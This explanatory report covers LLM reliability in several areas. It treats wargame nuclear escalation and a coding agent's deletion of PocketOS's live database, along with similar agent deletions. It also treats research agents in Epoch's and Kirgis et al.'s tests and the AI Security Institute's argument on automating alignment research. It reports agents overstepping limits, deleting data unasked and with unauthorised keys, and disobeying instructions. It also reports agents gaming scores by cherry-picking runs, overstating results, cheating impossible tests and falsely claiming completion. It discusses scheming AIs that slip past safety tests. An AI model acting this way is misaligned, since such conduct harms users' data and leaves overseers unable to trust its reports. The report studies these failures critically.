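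Both studies also include robustness tests, which can reveal errors even when the correct answer isn't known. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the version of the scenario in which its side was already winning, and the model launched a nuclear strike in 40% of runs. The rate rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, but was 37% with an instruction to reason in Japanese. The prompt was in English each time. The language a model reasons in has no bearing on whether a nuclear strike is justified, so this difference is a robustness failure.

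A model's advice can also change when it is asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models each question five times, with the options in random order. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

The models also recommended nuclear threats or strikes more often for some countries than for others, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the same action may make more sense for one than for another.

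Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that wargames can expose a model's failures but can't establish that it is safe to use. The same is true of consistency checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions but also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

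## A coding agent that deleted a company's database

Payne's crises were simulated, but coding agents already work on systems that businesses depend on. On 24 April 2026, one of them took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a tool that lets a language model write code and run commands, and the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

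The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a version of the software where developers try out changes before customers see them, when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a block of cloud storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access key it found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the key for a minor purpose and did not know it could also delete data.

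The volume held the live database. Railway, the hosting company, carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and the backups were also lost.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether the rest of the data was recoverable.

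Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a message of 27 April in which Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data. The harm was therefore a chaotic weekend and a lot of manual work, rather than the permanent loss the first reports described. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident database, reports "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery.

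### The agent's error and the host's faults

Crane listed Cursor's failures separately from Railway's and left the model's own responsibility for a later article. He complained that Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands, yet its agent broke a written rule against running them without being asked. He concluded that such rules are only advice to a model, and that the software that runs a command has to enforce the limits.

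Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts match on the main events but differ on some of the faults.

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | One request deleted the volume at once | True for requests from software, but people using the website had 48 hours to undo a deletion |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went too | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept separate copies offsite |
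| Access keys | Every key could do everything | Narrower keys existed, but the website did not make the choice clear |

Fixing almost any one of these faults would have prevented the deletion or made it a minor nuisance. They would have been faults even without an AI, since a tired engineer with the same key could have deleted the same volume. Crane's company was also partly responsible, because it had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. He now advises other customers to check whether they have one.

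The agent's own, narrower error was to take a destructive step that nobody had requested, with a key nobody had given it for the job, and without finding out what the volume contained. Abdelwahab argues that agents are more prone to this than people, who usually know why they are running a command and stop to ask for help after a mistake. He offers no measurements, and Railway had an interest in drawing attention to the agent.

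### What the agent's explanation is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying". It wrote that it had assumed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not read Railway's documentation. Many news reports treated this reply as a confession.

Some of the agent's statement can be checked against other evidence. The log of commands shows what the agent ran and which documents it opened, and Crane says the rules it quoted match Cursor's published instructions and his own. The agent's claim that it guessed can't be checked this way, because it describes what led to the action. When the agent wrote the statement, the conversation already contained the deletion, the rules and an angry customer's question. A model that had never touched the database could have written much the same apology from that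 conversation. The reply also began by quoting an instruction never to guess, so the word "guessed" may have come from there.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that AI agents can be sycophantic, and accepting all the blame is an easy way to agree with someone who is upset. People's explanations of their own behaviour have similar weaknesses. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position.

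After an accident, an agent can also be wrong about whether the damage can be undone. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, said that a coding agent made by the company Replit had deleted his live database. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he restored it.

The statement fits the facts of the PocketOS case, so it is a reasonable hypothesis. But it doesn't show whether the agent had a false belief about the volume or never considered which environment it was in. The text it wrote before the deletion would be better evidence. Better still, researchers could rebuild the situation with dummy data and run it several hundred times, labelling the volume "live customer data" in half of the runs. If the label prevented most deletions, missing information would be a large part of the cause. The runs would also show whether the deletion was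 a typical response or a rare one.

### Whether the incidents form a pattern

Journalists soon connected PocketOS with other cases. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* discussed it alongside the Replit incident, which Replit's chief executive had called "unacceptable". According to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course provider DataTalks.Club, was moving a website to new servers when Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the live systems and their backups. The agent had run destructive commands in Terraform, a tool for setting up and removing servers. The entry says Grigorev lost the data, but it may omit a later recovery, since the OECD's database also left out PocketOS's.

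In July 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a database after mistaking a live environment for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Two months later, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

These cases look alike partly because of how they reached the public. An agent doesn't make the news if it checks before deleting a file, or if it deletes the wrong one and restores it a minute later. Suppose agents do 10 million jobs a week on live systems, and one job in a million ends in a disastrous deletion. There will be ten disasters a week, enough for steady news coverage. If the error rate then falls to a tenth while use grows twentyfold, there will be 20 a week, and agents will seem to be getting worse. The number of stories about Claude is likewise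 weak evidence about its safety unless one knows how much of this work Claude does.

News coverage also leaves out errors of excessive caution. An agent might interrupt its user with unnecessary questions far more often than it acts rashly, but journalists wouldn't report that. So the reports alone cannot show that agents tend to act when they should ask. They may also exaggerate how often agents confess, because a remorseful quotation makes a good headline.

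Developers' own tests are better evidence, because developers choose the tasks before they know the results. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, two months before the PocketOS deletion, described risky actions the model took without permission in coding tasks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

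One of OpenAI's internal cases closely resembles what happened at PocketOS. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that a user approved removing three named virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and deleted the work on them.

These cases are fairly good evidence that agents from at least two developers sometimes exceed their instructions. The narrower description, that the agent acted on an unverified assumption about which system was which, fits PocketOS, the July case and the virtual machines. It fits Replit less well, because Lemkin had told that agent to make no changes and its main failure was disobeying him.

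### Why a model might learn to guess

One possible cause is how developers grade models. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models confidently state falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses never scores worse than one that admits ignorance, and usually scores better.

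Suppose a wrong answer instead costs *c* points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

Declining to answer scores zero, so guessing pays only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.20 | −0.60 | −7.00 |
| 50% | +0.50 | 0.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | −1.00 |
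| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |
| Worth guessing above | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The film quiz, in which a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, corresponds to the middle column. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in a test's instructions so that a model can adjust how sure it needs to be before answering.

The scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. A later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. o4-mini wins 24 to 22 if errors carry no penalty, but loses −51 to −4 if each error subtracts one point.

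Kalai and colleagues were writing about factual answers, but their argument also applies to agents. Suppose a developer trains an agent on coding tasks and rewards it only if the finished program passes its tests. The agent runs into a login problem and has a fix with a 30% chance of working. Trying the fix has an expected reward of 0.3, while stopping to ask has a reward of zero. If the training environment contains nothing valuable to delete, a reckless fix that fails scores no worse than a cautious one that fails. An agent trained this way might well treat an action as allowed unless somebody has forbidden it. According to eWeek, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 this way in its report on the model.

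Anthropic has not published enough detail about the rewards it used to show whether this explains the PocketOS deletion. Developers may already penalise destructive actions in training. A penalty also works only if the model can tell when it is unsure. If the agent was 99% confident that the volume belonged to staging, going ahead would have had a positive expected score even in the last column. In that case the problem was its calibration, and grading guesses more harshly would have helped only by teaching it to be less confident.

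If very large penalties require an agent to be 99.9% sure before each step, it will ask so many questions that its users may switch the questions off.

### A hundred steps and a one-minute check

Small error rates matter more the longer an agent works. If each step has a 99% chance of succeeding, and any failed step makes the whole job fail, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

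| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets the agent work about ten times as long with the same chance of success. This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because agents often notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent that is 99% reliable at each step repairs half of its errors, its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 61%.

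The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that an agent misunderstands one job in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no errors in the other 99. Its steps are still 99% reliable on average, yet 99% of its jobs succeed. So a developer can't tell from an agent's average error rate alone how long it can safely run.

Most failed steps only waste time, so it makes sense to check the few that could do serious damage. Suppose a deletion has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting the wrong data, which would cost the company $50,000. The expected loss is $50. If an engineer's time costs $2 a minute, a one-minute check is worthwhile as long as it would catch more than one in 25 of these errors. A check that caught every error would be worthwhile even if the chance of error were only one in 20,000. A mistake that costs $10 to fix and happens 1% of the time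 has an expected loss of 10 cents, which is less than the $2 cost of checking for it.

Checks are less useful when people approve requests without reading them. An engineer who has confirmed 300 harmless requests will probably confirm the next one too. The wording also matters. A request to delete a volume with a long serial number might have told Crane no more than the agent knew, but "this volume holds your live database" would almost certainly have stopped him. He also wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner, because otherwise the agent could act on its assumption and confirm the deletion itself.

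### Making deletions reversible

A reversible design reduces the damage from errors that a confirmation step fails to prevent. After the incident, Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software, as it already did for those made on its website. Railway (2026) told customers that an "overeager agent" could no longer wipe out data with a single request. Abdelwahab says the company now delays the deletion of backups too.

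This protection works even if nobody knows why agents make such mistakes and no engineer is paying attention at the right moment. In the example above, if an undo button cut the cost of a wrong deletion from $50,000 to $100, the expected loss would fall from $50 to 10 cents, and the check would no longer be worth a minute of an engineer's time.

Somebody still has to notice the error before the delay runs out. Crane noticed almost immediately because his customers' systems stopped working. If an agent deleted a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, the data would be gone by Sunday evening, before the staff returned to work. Many actions can't be undone, such as emailing every customer or releasing a password. For those, the practical alternatives are to check the action beforehand or to withhold the agent's power to take it.

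### What developers report for newer models

Developers say newer models are less likely to cause this kind of damage. OpenAI, for example, lists data loss among the harms that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to cause. It tested several models on computer tasks it had selected because they tended to provoke misbehaviour. The rate of bad outcomes was 2.4% for Astra, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI also says that if a user doesn't reply, Astra will carry on with sensible assumptions but wait for an answer before consequential decisions.

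These are a developer's results on its own test, and the tasks were unusually difficult, so the rates don't show how often an agent would do damage in ordinary use. The comparison between OpenAI's two models is more informative, because both were tested on the same tasks with the same software. OpenAI also tested both with an automated reviewer that can block an agent's actions. The reviewer cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 22.0% to 4.3%, and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. Adding the reviewer to GPT-5.6 Sol therefore reduced the rate almost as much as switching to the newer model, Astra, without it.

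Anthropic was more guarded about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

A newer model isn't always safer than the one before it. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did.

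## AI doing research, including safety research

Crane noticed within minutes that his database was gone, but a mistaken research finding can mislead people for years. AI companies still want agents to do more of their research, including research on whether AI systems are safe.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way of training language models. The best agent achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had made with a method the agent had never seen. The agents also wrote reports that overstated how effective and original their methods were.

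### Reinventing a training method

Epoch built the test, InnovationEval, around a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither could use the internet. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run one AI chip for 125 days. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

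The score is the share of SDPO's gain that an agent's method achieves. Suppose the existing method gets a model to 50 points on a test and SDPO gets it to 60. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the gain, or 53.5 points. But Sol's method made training much slower, and some of its gain came from rerunning experiments until a lucky score appeared. When Epoch left out the lucky scores and compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, Sol's share fell to 15%, or 51.5 points. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

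Newer models' training data probably covered SDPO, so Epoch tested whether they could reproduce it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 began rebuilding it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so a lack of ideas can't be the only obstacle.

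The comparison is harsh on the models because SDPO worked well enough to publish, and the test doesn't count failed human attempts at new training methods. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same budget and count all their results. InnovationEval also uses only one human method so far. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

### Fishing for a better score

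Epoch's researchers could judge the write-ups because they also had the agents' results and transcripts. The transcripts showed that both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, knowing that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own.

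Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, which would look as good as Sol's real gain in the example above. A single run is as likely to fall below the average as above it, but the best of ten is above it 99.9% of the time. Picking the best run therefore turns random error into systematic error. Reporting the average of all ten would avoid this, as would training once more and reporting only the new score.

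The agents also exaggerated their originality in the write-ups. They described their new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that their reasoning showed they had used. GPT-6 Astra didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the code for that name. Because the individual statements weren't exactly false, a reader could have checked each one and still come away with the wrong impression.

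Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The exaggeration always favoured the agent, so readers should expect similar write-ups to overstate their results. Knowing this helps only a little, because they still have to find out how much of each claimed gain is real.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch also tests models on work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test of six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task, without human help.

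Graders then counted how many of the requirements for an employee's work the model met. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. Hong reported a second test in November with newer models.

| Model | Test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 65% |

The two models in the November rows are roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in how much useful work they do. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but below the standard for employees.

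A model that scores 65% may have met only the easier requirements, so the score doesn't show that it can do 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

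The tests may also understate progress. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. If Epoch keeps dropping the tasks that models master, the average could stay level while the models take over more of the work.

In November, Hong found several recurring faults in how models handled the research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. These faults are worse in combination, because comparing a first draft with better work is a good way to improve it, and a model that prefers its own draft gains little from the comparison.

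Self-preference differs from the shared mistakes that make one model a poor grader of another, because the model is shown better work and still chooses its own. To measure this, researchers could collect pairs of drafts, one of them the model's own, in which independent experts agree on the better one, then count the model's wrong choices. If the model's draft was better in half of the pairs, random errors would favour it about as often as the other draft. The experts should come from outside Epoch, because Epoch's staff may also prefer work in their own style.

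### Two papers that the experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions where there was no score to improve. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent received the main question of each paper and wrote its own paper about it. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

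One question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt, and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model usually handles. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and a separate budget for experiments.

The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the table-data paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. The authors also found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

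The agents gave up on those ideas too soon. The one working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction in the 110 hours left before its original deadline. It had tested those approaches on small or artificial data sets, then concluded that no method of the kind it wanted could work, which Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called "a huge leap".

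Suppose an agent has three good ideas, and a small experiment detects a good idea only 30% of the time. If the agent drops each idea after one failed experiment, it will drop all three about 34% of the time (0.7³). With a larger experiment that detects a good idea 80% of the time, it will drop all three less than 1% of the time (0.2³). The agents also tried their boldest ideas first, so dropping ideas after one failure left them with their least interesting ones.

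The agents did not change course in response to criticism. They had to submit their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This copy never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the experts' main objections, including that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. But it listed serious problems next to minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

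The internal reviewer was also too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts firmly rejected. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this tool can't be trusted on its own.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. Most of the same faults appeared, but Sol managed its budget differently. Opus had finished both projects with more than half of its money unspent, while Sol spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours remaining. Both misjudged their resources, but a supervisor who expected Sol to underspend because Opus had would have been wrong.

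Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or faked results to make their papers more impressive. The subagents to which the main agent assigned parts of the work misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. In InnovationEval, by contrast, the agents knowingly inflated their scores. One possible reason is that InnovationEval gave its agents a number to raise, while Kirgis and colleagues told theirs that a reviewer would examine the whole paper. The models were also different, so the comparison can't show whether this is the reason.

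The small number of papers limits what the study can show. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Conference reviewing is itself inconsistent; two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A good control would give a human team the same six days and have the same people grade both sets of papers without knowing who wrote which.

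The leaders of the study acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, but they published the reviews and survey responses so others could check their interpretation. Before sharing any results, they surveyed 12 of their co-authors, whose median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents' papers would earn at least a "weak accept", so the rejections weren't a great surprise. The agents' engineering was much more surprising, because nine of the 11 respondents who described likely failures had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

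### Why safety research may be harder to hand over

A leading plan for making very powerful AI safe is to have AI agents do the research, with each generation helping people check the next. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. "Alignment" means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

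In their account, the research has to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming (their term for secretly pursuing a hidden goal). An assessment of low risk is useful only if it is calibrated.

The argument begins with the claim that assessing whether an AI is safe depends on open-ended tasks that people judge badly. Some open-ended tasks are easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down a precise rule for it. Safety is harder to judge because nobody can put a dangerous AI in a position to cause a catastrophe just to see what it does. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, studies of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and then have to decide how much they can learn about the real system from the results.

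Experts can get such judgements wrong for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it.

If people reward an agent for research that looks right to them, training removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. For example, if a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, training might remove 90% of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones.

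| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 100 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 92 | 11 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 28 | 19 |

The number of missed errors fell by only a third, while the number the reviewer caught fell by a factor of about eight, so counting only the caught errors would exaggerate the improvement. Training still helped in this example, but it could make research worse if the agent learned to disguise its errors. If 20 of the obvious errors had become subtle instead of disappearing, the reviewer would have missed 37 errors, more than before training. The agents that answered criticism with caveats may have been doing something similar, although nobody had trained them on those reviews.

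Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would alert the model it was testing. The evidence for this is mixed. Choosing the luckiest run, ignoring earlier work and mistaking a faulty set-up for a discovery are familiar from human research, but stranger mistakes would be less likely to appear in a list of errors that people caught.

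Agents can also produce research much faster than people can read it, and a reviewer in a hurry will catch fewer errors. Eventually the agents might rely on arguments that no person can follow.

The last step in the argument is that people may discover a mistake too late. In most fields, later experiments expose errors and researchers correct them, but if a safety assessment is too optimistic, a company might deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. The conclusion depends most on this step, which is also the hardest to test. If a faulty AI caused small, visible accidents before it could cause a large one, researchers would have a chance to learn from them. The argument is strongest for an AI that would behave well until it could do serious harm.

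Bowkis and colleagues offer some evidence that current agents misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But these are again errors that people caught. To measure how many errors people miss, researchers would have to plant some. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team hide errors in a set of papers and another team, with help from agents, try to find them. If the second team found 30 of 50 planted errors, it would probably miss at least 40% of similar errors that occurred naturally, and more if the planted errors were easier to spot.

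### Ten clean tests with a shared flaw

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment can be wrong even if none of the studies behind it contains a mistake. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that an AI is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading.

Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that an AI is scheming, and it then passes ten tests. Each test misses a scheming AI 10% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The ten passes are less reassuring if the tests tend to miss the same scheming AIs.

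| How the tests' misses are related | Chance that all ten miss a scheming AI | Chance that the AI is scheming after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 40 billion |
| 1% chance of a flaw that defeats every test, otherwise independent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 401 |
| Always miss together | 1 in 10 | 1 in 41 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. In the bottom row, the probability that an AI is scheming and passes is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the probability that it is safe and passes is 0.8, so an AI that passes has a 0.02/0.82, or 1 in 41, chance of scheming. A single test would give the same assurance.

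The middle row is more realistic and perhaps more worrying. Each test still misses 10% of the time, and the correlation between any two tests is only about 0.09, which researchers could easily fail to notice. The formula for the effective number of independent opinions counts the ten tests as 5.5 independent ones, which would all miss a scheming AI about three times in a million, but the real figure is one in a hundred. The formula works for averages, but the danger here is that every test fails at once, and a rare shared flaw is enough to cause that.

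More tests of the same kind would hardly help. If an eleventh test relied on the same flawed assumption, the chance that all of them miss would stay at about 1%. An equally fallible test that didn't rely on it would cut that chance to about 0.1%. So when researchers choose their next test, avoiding the same assumptions matters more than especially high accuracy.

It is hard to know which assumptions the tests share. A shared technique is easy to spot, but a bias that many agents learned from the same training data is not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Using only a few key papers would simplify the map, but if an agent selected them, people would have to trust its choice. The paper doesn't estimate how strongly real safety studies are correlated, so the size of the problem is unknown.

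### Success on tasks with a test

A critic could answer that AI is already succeeding at research, and not only on the Riemann hypothesis. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a computer-checked AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model and, by its third day, had proved a quantum conjecture from 2008.

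These results don't answer the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, which is about work that nobody can check reliably. In the Yang–Mills case, the physicists accepted the proof but said that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit. InnovationEval's agents made the same kind of omission. A proof checker doesn't establish who had the ideas first, so even a proof that passes can have this problem.

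Progress on measurable research tasks has also been fast. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between a basic method and the best human entries in machine-learning competitions. By October 2026, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was better than human experts at designing experiments. The model chose the experiments for eight research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them, so the test didn't reward programming skill. The best expert used 2.3 times as much computing on experiments as Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

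TasteVal is the best evidence here that agents have research judgement, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed to invent a training method in InnovationEval. But each TasteVal problem came with a score, so the model could see whether an experiment had helped. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what counted as progress, without the quick, clear feedback that helps people develop good intuition.

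The rate of progress also depends on the measure. The best models' ability has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by the amount of computing needed to match an expert. It has doubled only about every 14.6 months when measured by their final scores, with no sign of a recent acceleration.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on how much a better model helps a human researcher. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

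In a separate assessment in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The doubling is good evidence that AI already speeds up the development of more capable AI, but much weaker evidence about safety research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can usually measure capabilities directly, so they can train a model, test it and quickly try again. If AI speeds up that cycle but helps less with judging whether a model is safe, safety research will fall further behind, even if it also gets faster.

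### Easier tasks and better oversight

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for tasks that people can't judge well. One is to train them on related tasks that are easier to judge and hope the skill carries over (generalisation). For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, where the answers are known, and then design a new experiment to test whether a model is honest.

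An agent that predicts the results of existing honesty tests well may also be able to judge new experiments, since it has probably learned something about what makes models behave honestly. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent could become excellent at predicting the wrong thing. Researchers also couldn't confirm that the skill had carried over, because they would have to judge the new experiment themselves, which people do badly. They would need a theory that predicts when skills carry over, or a better way to judge new experiments.

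The gap between TasteVal and Kirgis and colleagues' study is a reason for caution, because an agent that designs good experiments when it has a score may still abandon good ideas when it doesn't have one. Testing the same current model on both kinds of task would show how much of the skill carries over.

The other approach is scalable oversight, which helps people judge work too difficult for them to judge unaided. In one version, two AI systems debate whether a piece of research is sound, and a person settles only the point their disagreement depends on. In others, an AI breaks a large question into smaller ones that people can answer.

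Some of the smaller questions will still be hard. A person might have to decide how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one, and experts could disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think that splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Nobody knows how often the parts are easier to judge in safety research.

Combining the answers is harder. If a conclusion follows logically from five statements, people can check each statement and accept the conclusion. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities, and as with the ten clean tests, the result can be badly wrong when people overlook a shared flaw. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method of scalable oversight handles this well.

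The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study found many of the same faults as the experts, which offers some hope for better oversight. If AI reviewers can recognise bad research more reliably than agents can avoid producing it, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts to train better agents. But both papers in the study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. A proper test would check whether the reviewers can tell strong papers from weak ones.

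Researchers can test both approaches on problems whose answers are already known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and finished research that is too recent for a model to have seen. InnovationEval's write-ups would suit this, because Epoch's researchers have already identified the exaggerated claims. Groups of non-experts could read them with different kinds of AI help, such as a debate or a list of points to check, and the researchers could count the exaggerations each group found.
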